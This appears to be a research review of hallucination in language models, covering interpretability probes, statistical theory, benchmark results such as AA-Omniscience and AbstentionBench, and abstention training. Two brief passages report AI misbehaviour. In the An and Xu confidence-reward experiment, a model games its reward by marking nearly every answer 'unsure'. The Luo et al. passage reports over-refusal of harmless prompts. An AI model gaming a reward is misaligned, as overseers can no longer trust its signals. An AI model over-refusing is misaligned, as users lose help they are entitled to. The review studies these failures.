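The best evidence that particular neurons cause false answers comes from the narrower task of citing academic papers. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked 108,000 of the references. The models got authors wrong more often than any other part of a reference. When Qwen2.5-32B had to list 15 papers at a time, it gave the right title for 40% of them and the right authors for 13%.

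The researchers then trained probes on this model to detect errors in individual parts of a reference, such as author, title or year errors. The probes scored AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the part they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Next, Chen and colleagues searched for neurons linked to errors in each part of a reference. They used a penalty that tends to keep correlated neurons together, and they favored neurons that were selected repeatedly across different samples of the data. Both choices reduce the problem that Cavus and colleagues found. Suppressing the neurons made the references more accurate, though some parts improved more than others, and amplifying them caused more errors. Suppressing random neurons did not bring the same improvement.

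A small group of neurons can affect how often a model makes a specific kind of error. But if wrong authors and wrong titles in the same reference involve different neurons, suppressing all false answers this way would require finding a separate group for each kind of fact. Each group could also affect true answers of the same kind.

### A false choice with no single source

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of a false output in a more realistic setting. They had Qwen2.5-7B operate live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page, and the model had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that wasn't on the list. For example, when it had to find a used Tesla on the car dealer CarMax's website, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among its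 options, which included a link labeled "Shop".

The researchers amplified or weakened many combinations of attention heads and MLP layers. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in one layer and halved the output of three MLP layers. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid. Strongly amplifying a single MLP layer could also make a valid action invalid, but the model then usually produced gibberish rather than a plausible element such as a search box. No small set of components seemed to cause the natural errors.

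The part of the prompt that mattered also varied. Scrambling the list of actions often changed the model's choice, but in about half of the valid steps the model had used the same element before and could copy it from the record of its earlier actions. A method that looks for one source across all examples would miss this variation.

A direction in the hidden states worked much better than any set of components. A probe predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering along the direction of a similar probe, as the model began to name the element, corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering would correct about 277 of every 1,000 actions and spoil about 47.

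Much of that benefit disappeared when Aghzal and colleagues presented the list of actions as numbered text instead of in JSON, a structured data format. The direction was evidently tied to the prompt's format as well as to the error. Errors in this task are also easier to correct than false recall because the prompt lists every valid action.

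## What statistical theory says about avoiding false answers

The results so far depend on the components of particular models. Mathematical results about learning can apply more broadly, because they concern only the data a learner receives and what it outputs. Theorists have taken two approaches to whether any learner can avoid false answers without losing true ones.

### Generating statements and judging them

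Kalai, Nachum and colleagues analyze pretraining in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They prove that a model can't generate only valid responses unless its probabilities also separate valid responses from false ones.

They begin with a finite set of plausible responses, each either valid or false. The training text contains only valid ones, so falsehoods in the data can't explain any errors. They then imagine a test in which half of the items are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false responses picked at random. Any language model can serve as a judge. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1 ÷ (number of false responses), and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is

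rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × share of test items misjudged − (valid responses ÷ false responses) − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. To calculate δ, take all the responses the model accepts and compare the total probability it gives them with how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes this difference toward zero. As long as there is a difference, the model could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

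A model can misjudge a response in two ways. If it accepts a false response, it generates that response at least twice as often as the response appears in the test. If it rejects a valid response, it gives little probability to something that occurs in the training text. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other rejected responses, and most of it goes to false ones because they far outnumber the valid ones.

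Suppose a model must give the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in its training data, and it can't abstain. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are false. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which counts for half of the test, so the misjudged share is 50%. δ is zero because the model accepts no dates. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

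The bound is much less informative about confident errors. If the model put all its probability on one wrong date, δ would be 1 and the bound would fall to zero, even though the model would be wrong every time.

### Facts that appear only once

A real collection of documents includes some birthdays and omits others. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose ten statements give birthdays: five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different local official's. The share of statements that are the only one about their subject, called the singleton rate, is two in ten, so there is roughly a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

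In their model of arbitrary facts, each answer is random and independent of all the others, and "I don't know" is always a valid response. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (false answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 false dates per person, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. The researchers also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is nearly tight.

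The learner that the researchers construct memorizes every birthday it has seen, even those that appeared only once, and makes all its errors on people whose birthdays it has never seen. The number of birthdays that appeared once indicates only how often users will ask about such people, assuming they ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training can't depend on a birthday that never appears in the data. The mathematics is the same as if someone picked that date at random after training, so no learner can prepare for it.

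An earlier version of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, includes an example of this kind of guessing. The researchers asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the right date is in autumn.

Adding abstentions to the training text does not solve the problem, because the calibrated learner copies how often people abstain without learning to abstain when it lacks the answer. If half the birthday questions in the text are followed by a date and half by "I don't know", the learner also gives a date half the time when asked about someone new, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

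A model that memorized the known birthdays and always abstained on the rest would make no errors. Its δ would roughly equal the singleton rate, and the lower bound would fall to zero. So the theorem allows a model that never hallucinates, provided it is no longer calibrated to its training text. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence and write that models should be poorly calibrated after the later stages of training.

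### Why regularities are different

The theorem does not predict errors where the training text contains a pattern that a model can learn. Pretrained models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows regular patterns. They also rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Capitals are as arbitrary as birthdays, but nearly all appear many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is close to zero.

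A question can be new and still have an answer that follows from the training text, such as whether Obama's birthplace is further west than Presley's. A good enough learner can judge such answers correctly, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. Errors are unavoidable only when the answer is independent of everything in the training data and the model answers anyway.

Many questions lie between these extremes. In Wang, Dong and colleagues' experiment with invented people, surnames usually predicted the right attribute, but not always. The trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping correct guesses comes from the data, so no change to the model's components would remove it.

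A model can also make errors because it can't represent a pattern that the text contains. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't use the first word to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", the model must be wrong at least half the time.

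The researchers suggest that poor representation may also explain invented references, since most publications are mentioned in several places. Associated hallucinations about famous people probably have the same cause. Obama's birthplace appears in many documents, so a low singleton rate can't explain why a model gets it wrong.

### When guessing beats abstaining

Developers try to correct these errors after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort because they count only correct answers, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, so guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

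A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, and the chance of being right is p, then

expected score of a guess = p − L × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). The table shows this threshold for several penalties, with the expected score of a guess that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 60% |
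|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, only WildBench gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was small. Under its grading instructions, an answer containing hallucinations could still score higher than an unhelpful "I don't know".

They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

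When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would count and that it should guess if unsure, it abstained on 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's under the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. By abstaining more often before this instruction, it had therefore avoided nearly ten wrong answers for every right answer it lost. The instruction did not change the model's parameters, so how readily the model answered was at least partly separate from what it could answer.

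### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose using open rubrics, which means telling the model in each test question how errors are penalized. To test the idea, they applied a simple method for reducing hallucination to four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged the two consistent and abstained otherwise. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The error rates are calculated from the study's rounded scores.

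| Model | Correct | Correct with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check avoided roughly two to four wrong answers for every correct answer it lost, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

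When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive because the researchers changed the method there, so that when the model's answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. The check also improved every score at a penalty of 1 when the question didn't mention the penalty, so penalizing errors is enough to reward this method. Stating the rule allows one model to guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when the penalty is high.

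At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They had been given the rule but overestimated their chances of being right. A scoring rule can reward caution only to the extent that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. If a model assigns a 90% probability to Obama having been born in Chicago, it will give that answer even when a wrong answer loses three points.

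The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favor, but the researchers did not train models under different rules. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty in ordinary questions, and that classifying responses only as correct, wrong or abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

### Consistency and breadth

The other approach, language generation in the limit, drops the assumption of calibration. In this framework, a language is an infinite set of valid strings, which can stand for true statements. The learner is given a list of candidate languages but is not told which is the true one. It sees one valid string after another and must produce valid strings it has not seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any list of candidates, even an infinite one, some learner eventually stops making errors.

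Such a learner may achieve this by using only a tiny part of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, therefore study consistency and breadth together. A generator is consistent if, with enough training data, it can't produce any invalid string. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string it has not already seen. For example, a model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it has almost no breadth.

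They prove that for most interesting collections of candidate languages, no generator that writes one token at a time can have both properties.

Suppose, for example, that the candidate languages are "all whole numbers", "all whole numbers from −1 up", "all whole numbers from −2 up", and so on. A learner has seen many numbers, none of them below −3. It can avoid errors by naming only large positive numbers, which are valid in every candidate language. To achieve breadth, it must also decide whether to include −4. Including it is a hallucination if the true language begins at −3, but leaving it out loses breadth if the true language contains all whole numbers.

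More examples don't resolve the question. An adversary can show the learner numbers from −3 up until the learner settles on exactly that range, as a learner with both properties eventually must. The adversary then shows numbers from −4 up until the learner settles on the new range, and keeps extending the range down by one in this way forever. The adversary eventually shows every whole number, so the true language is "all whole numbers", but the learner settles on a wrong range infinitely many times.

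The general proof uses earlier results by Gold and Angluin about identifying a language from valid examples. If a generator had both properties, its possible outputs would match the unseen part of the true language. Checking which strings it could produce would identify the true language among the candidates. Gold and Angluin showed that no method can identify the true language from valid examples for most interesting collections of languages, so no such generator can exist for those collections.

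### Ways around the impossibility

The result doesn't apply if valid examples are enough to identify the true language, as they are when the list of candidates is finite. It also doesn't apply if the learner sees invalid strings labeled as invalid. With these negative examples, the learner can achieve both consistency and breadth for every list of candidates. In the example with numbers, labeling −4 as invalid would rule out "all whole numbers" and every range that begins at −4 or below. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback after pretraining can serve as negative examples.

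Another way to avoid hallucination is to require less breadth. It helps to let a generator miss a fixed fraction of the valid strings, but not to let it miss only a finite number, at least if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Kleinberg and Wei place all strings in a fixed order and measure what share of the true language a generator produces in longer and longer stretches of that order. They showed that, for any list of candidate languages, a generator can eventually stop hallucinating and still cover half of the true language. No generator can guarantee more than half, because the adversary can show the other strings first and repeated strings don't count.

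A small rate of hallucination can allow more breadth under some conditions. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) give each string a deadline, with earlier ones for simpler or more plausible strings. They prove that learners that eventually stop hallucinating can't guarantee covering any positive share of the language on time, however late the deadlines are. If the learner can keep hallucinating at a rate that falls toward zero, it can again cover half, as long as the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's position in the order.

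The required error rate depends on the deadlines. If the deadline for the string in position i is step i², the error rate must fall more slowly than 1 ÷ √t, where t is the number of steps so far. At the millionth step, this limit is about one error in a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

Their learner usually follows a cautious generator, but occasionally it picks a candidate language at random and outputs the next unused string from it. If that string is valid, the learner has correctly gone beyond its examples, and if not, it has hallucinated. The same step produces both outcomes, and the learner can't determine which one it has produced.

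*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) finds a similar benefit when the adversary permanently withholds part of the language. This is closer to real training, since no collection of documents contains every true statement. If the learner sees a tenth of the language and must eventually stop making errors, the best known guarantee is that it covers 5% of the language. If it may keep making errors, but ever more rarely, the paper's formula guarantees 90%.

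Allowing more hallucination doesn't always improve coverage. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct a collection of languages, too large to list one language at a time, for which no rate of hallucination guarantees that a generator covers more than a vanishing share of the target language.

### Applying the theorems to real models

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the two approaches treat abstention differently. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, whereas under the impossibility result a generator that always abstains on some true statement lacks breadth because it can't produce that statement. Together, the theorems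 allow for a model that never gives a false answer, as long as there are some true statements it never produces.

The loss of breadth may matter little in practice. Under the theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues, a single missing statement is a failure, even if nobody would ever ask about it. The theorem also doesn't account for how likely each output is. Because of the softmax, a language model can in principle produce any string, true or false. By these definitions it has breadth and is inconsistent, whether it hallucinates once in three answers or once in a trillion. The theorem doesn't predict how often a model will give false answers.

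Results about the limit also don't bound how long a learner takes to reach good behavior. It could make billions of errors first and still satisfy the definitions. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes the basic framework as assigning no probabilities to strings and placing no limit on the learner's computing power. Allowing unlimited computing power makes the impossibility results stronger, since adding more wouldn't help, but the positive results may depend on learners that nobody could build. It is also unclear which collection of candidate languages would represent real facts about the world.

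The theorem by Kalai and colleagues is closer to practice because it covers finite amounts of data and gives an error rate. The researchers cite a study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the relationship between hallucination, single mentions and calibration. But the bound applies to pretrained models, and later training can break the calibration it depends on, so we can't use it to calculate how often a released assistant will hallucinate.

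None of these theorems shows that true and false answers come from the same components. A model with one set of components for recall and another for guessing would face the same bounds as a model that used one set for both. (Huang and colleagues' one-layer theory does depend on the network's structure, but it concerns which inferences training produces, not whether errors are avoidable.)

A model that can search for a birthday falls outside the theorems' assumptions because it has information that was not in its training data, so the singleton rate no longer limits its accuracy. A reliable fact-checker that rejects false statements could provide the negative examples that make consistency and breadth compatible. But if nobody has published a person's birthday, a search will find nothing, and the model must still abstain or guess.

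## How accuracy and guessing vary across released models

In theory, a model can avoid every false answer by abstaining on some questions. Tests of commercial models show how often they abstain in practice, and whether the models that answer the most questions correctly also make up the most answers. These tests measure only what models write, but they cover much larger and newer models than most studies of internal activity.

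### What a hallucination rate counts

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

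The formula doesn't include correct answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and give no partial answers. The first has a hallucination rate of 50%, so it gives false answers to 20 of the other 40 questions and abstains on the rest. With a rate of 4%, the second gives about two false answers and abstains on 38. A quarter of the first model's answers are false, compared with about 3% of the second's.

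The rate can mislead when models differ in accuracy. On 100 questions, a model with 90 right and 10 wrong has a rate of 100%, but it gives half as many false answers as a model with 20 right and a rate of 25%, which gives 20. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%, the best possible. In September 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The company's main score therefore subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which amounts to a one-point penalty for each error.

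Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess, but the formula counts every wrong answer. If a model has firmly learned the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago, that answer counts the same as a random city guessed as Brenda Johnston's birthplace. The rate therefore combines associated and unassociated hallucinations.

A model's hallucination rate can vary widely depending on the measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which was later changed to 2%. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. On AA-Omniscience, Astra's rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%. Both measures favor the newer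 model, but readers can't tell from a single percentage how many correct answers a model gave or how often it abstained.

### Leading models in fall 2026

The table shows results on version 1.1 of the test, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. The figures for the Gemini models and the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Opus 5.5's accuracy follows from its hallucination rate of 50% and its main score of 48, because 65 correct answers and 17 wrong ones give that score. The hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1 follows from its accuracy and its score of 46.

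| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% |

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and ranked its accuracy second, behind the new Claude Fable 5.2. If the ranking includes Fable 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra got at least about 68% of the questions right and no more than about 19% wrong.

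Among these models, those with more correct answers also guess more, perhaps partly because some guesses are correct. Opus 5.5 attempted about 20 more questions per hundred than Gemini 4 Carbon, and got about 7 more right and 13 more wrong. Carbon may have stored just as many facts as Opus but declined to answer when it was less sure. Kalai and colleagues saw the same effect within one model when GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose after they told it to guess.

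Of the two Gemini models, Carbon attempted about 12 or 13 more questions per hundred than Argon, and got 10 more right and only two or three more wrong. So either Carbon had stored more facts or Argon was abstaining on many questions that it could have answered.

Argon answered only about 2% of the questions wrongly, so it gave confident false answers to at most that share. It may still have stored many false associations and abstained on the questions that would have revealed them.

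Rates from different versions of the test are not comparable. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for that model on the previous version. A month later, on version 1.1, its hallucination rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's had only gone from 51% to 50%. Version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy, but the hallucination rate doesn't count correct answers, so removing them can't lower it. Something else about the test or the model probably changed.

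Memorized test questions do not seem to be a serious problem. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the published questions and on those Artificial Analysis keeps private was only 0.2 points.

### Less guessing from one model to the next

Comparing successive models from one company removes some differences between companies, but training still differs from one release to the next. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between the two. That works out to about 16 fewer wrong answers and one fewer correct answer per 100 questions.

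OpenAI reduced guessing without lowering accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points to 63%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 38 to 19 per 100 questions.

A company could get such results by making a model abstain more readily, by making it better at judging which of its answers are right, or both. If the earlier model guessed at nearly every question it was unsure about, abstaining more readily would lose few correct answers, because most of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The Gemini figures could therefore be explained without better judgment. The new models may also have learned more facts, which would hide any loss of correct answers from abstaining more.

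This trade-off is still much better than the one Nguyen and colleagues got by amplifying the components that promote abstention, which caused nearly one needless abstention for each false commitment it prevented. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since half of the questions in their study had no available answer, but developers evidently have better options than that kind of amplification.

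Progress has been uneven. On version 1.1, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both the rate and accuracy rose from Argon to Carbon. The change over a longer period is large, though. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 12 correct answers for every wrong one.

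### Questions that should not get a direct answer

All of these figures concern questions that have answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 questions a model should not answer directly. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't include the dog's weight.

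The researchers distinguish six scenarios, which can overlap:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight.
- It is unclear what the user is asking.

They also made unanswerable versions of math and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. A made-up example is a problem that asks only "How many apples does she have left?" A response counted as an abstention if it pointed out the missing information or expressed uncertainty. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human judgments 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

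The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Increasing Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed average recall.

More accurate models abstained better on some kinds of questions and worse on others. They abstained more on math problems with missing information but less on questions whose answers had changed since training, perhaps because a model that has stored the old answer is more likely to give it.

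### The effect of training models to reason

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared a DeepSeek R1 model with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The first model in each pair was built from the second by training it to reason at length. This training raised accuracy on answerable math and science problems but cut abstention on the unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in math and science, the subjects the training targeted.

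The reasoning models often made up the missing information instead of pointing out that it was missing. Their written reasoning contained more doubt than the original models' answers, but their final answers were usually definite. The reasoning models therefore had at least some of the information they needed to abstain.

Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate. But it did not get better at abstaining on one set of incomplete math problems, and it got worse on another. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

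The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a copy after each stage of training, which shows where the loss can occur. Training on example responses and then on preferences between responses improved abstention in most scenarios, though not when the context lacked a needed detail. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers that a program could check, reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers biases models toward giving definite answers, much as ordinary benchmarks reward guessing.

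A system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's question, partly reversed the effect. When the prompt described when the model should abstain, both kinds of model abstained more often, without many more needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that this fixes a basic inability to reason about uncertainty, but it does mean that the models could abstain on some of the questions they had been answering, with no change to their parameters.

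### What newer models have done since

The 24% figure comes from two openly available models of early 2025, and it doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon had its 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra had a lower rate than its predecessor when both ran at maximum effort. But a model that abstains when it can't recall a legal rule won't necessarily abstain when a question leaves out information it needs, such as a dog's weight.

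*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) used questions of both kinds. Its 3,000 questions are about invented things, events after a model's training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a document in the prompt. It scored 14 models from 0 to 1 by combining how often the model abstained or hedged, how often it avoided an unqualified false answer, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

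The scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models did almost perfectly on a separate test of finding information in a document. That skill can't explain the differences, but other abilities might, because a test that nearly every model passes barely separates the more capable models from the less capable ones. Models that were better at holding back were not reliably better at matching their confidence to their accuracy, but a comparison of only 14 models could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

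This study does not settle whether reasoning training still reduces abstention, because the researchers excluded every response in which a model used reasoning tokens.

### Guessing as a separate setting

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that developers can adjust how readily a model answers without changing much of what it can recall. The two Gemini 3 models are the clearest example among the commercial releases, and GPT-5-mini's response to different instructions is consistent with this.

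Neither case shows whether recall and guessing use the same components, because a model with shared components and one with separate components could produce the same percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Tests of factual recall also don't measure how well a model derives answers to new questions. Some of Artificial Analysis's other tests come closer. When it was released, Gemini 4 Carbon had the second-lowest hallucination rate of any model and the highest scores on HLE-Diamond, half of whose questions test reasoning, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. A model can therefore guess rarely about facts and still solve unfamiliar problems very well. However, Google's other improvements could have made up for some loss of ability from guessing less. Detecting such a loss would require comparing two versions of the same model that differ only in how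 readily they abstain.

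## What happens when training or steering suppresses hallucination

Researchers have come close to making that comparison by testing small open models before and after attempts to reduce their false answers. Most of the attempts worked to some extent. Their side effects ranged from almost nothing to the loss of more than half of a model's correct answers, and most of the studies measured only one or two of the possible side effects.

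### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The most direct way to suppress hallucination is to fine-tune a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gave an early explanation of why this can work.

When a training question concerns something the model knows, the model can reduce its training loss by connecting the question to what it has stored. An unfamiliar question gives it nothing to connect to, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call this a blind guess:

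blind guess = the answer probabilities with the lowest total loss over all unfamiliar training examples

The blind guess ignores what the question asks. They proposed that a model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, using multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version drifted toward giving all four letters equal probability, and the model trained on the second drifted toward B and C, whatever the right answer was.

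The researchers then trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained only on true answers, yet it learned to make up answers, giving more false ones as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were attached to random questions, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

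Rewards also affect whether a model guesses or abstains. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3, or −1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when an abstention also scored −3 and abstained when an abstention scored 0.

For longer texts, they rewarded each true fact and penalized each false one. A separate reward model predicted these scores, but it too could be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. Training it to give low scores in such cases helped. The share of true facts in biographies rose from 47% with ordinary fine-tuning to 64%, and in plot summaries from 45% to 80%. The texts contained at least as many true facts as before, so the gain came from leaving out false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the ordinary model invented a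 small yellow dog, while the new one only briefly described a series with puppets.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found that a small change to the training data can make models abstain more on questions with no known answer. They estimated which fine-tuning examples most affected abstention in four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, then rewrote the answers in 2.5% of the data as abstentions. This increased abstention on such questions in all four models, and by more than rewriting random examples did. They found no systematic loss of accuracy or general ability.

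The same method had a clearer drawback when Luo and colleagues used it to make a model refuse harmful requests. The model's score on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. They attribute this to over-refusal, but the score fell just as far when they rewrote the same examples to encourage compliance, so over-refusal may not be the whole explanation.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a trivia question was by how often the model got it wrong. By that measure, a question counts as unfamiliar even if its answer follows from stored facts, as long as the model usually fails to work it out. Their account also suggests that labeling such questions "I don't know" could teach a model to give up on derivations it might otherwise have learned to make, though they did not test this.

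### Rewarding a model for marking its own doubts

Refusal training can also make a model answer fewer direct questions correctly. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B lost nearly three in ten of its correct answers to such questions, and the loss can be much larger on questions unlike those in the training data.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) compared this kind of training with a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". A separate program groups answers that mean the same thing. If at least five answers agree, the model earns a reward for marking each of them "sure". It earns the same reward for marking answers in smaller groups "unsure". The model also earns a second reward for being right. Without the second reward, it learned to mark nearly everything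 "unsure", because it could easily earn the first by giving wrong answers that disagreed with one another.

The table shows how many questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly without abstaining. An "unsure" answer counts as an abstention. The training used only Pararel, a set of simple facts in fill-in-the-blank form.

| Questions | Before | After refusal fine-tuning | After the confidence reward |
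|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

Refusal fine-tuning looked acceptable on Pararel but lost more than half of the correct answers on each of the other sets. The confidence reward lost far fewer. It also raised accuracy on Pararel, probably because rewarding correct answers taught the model some of them.

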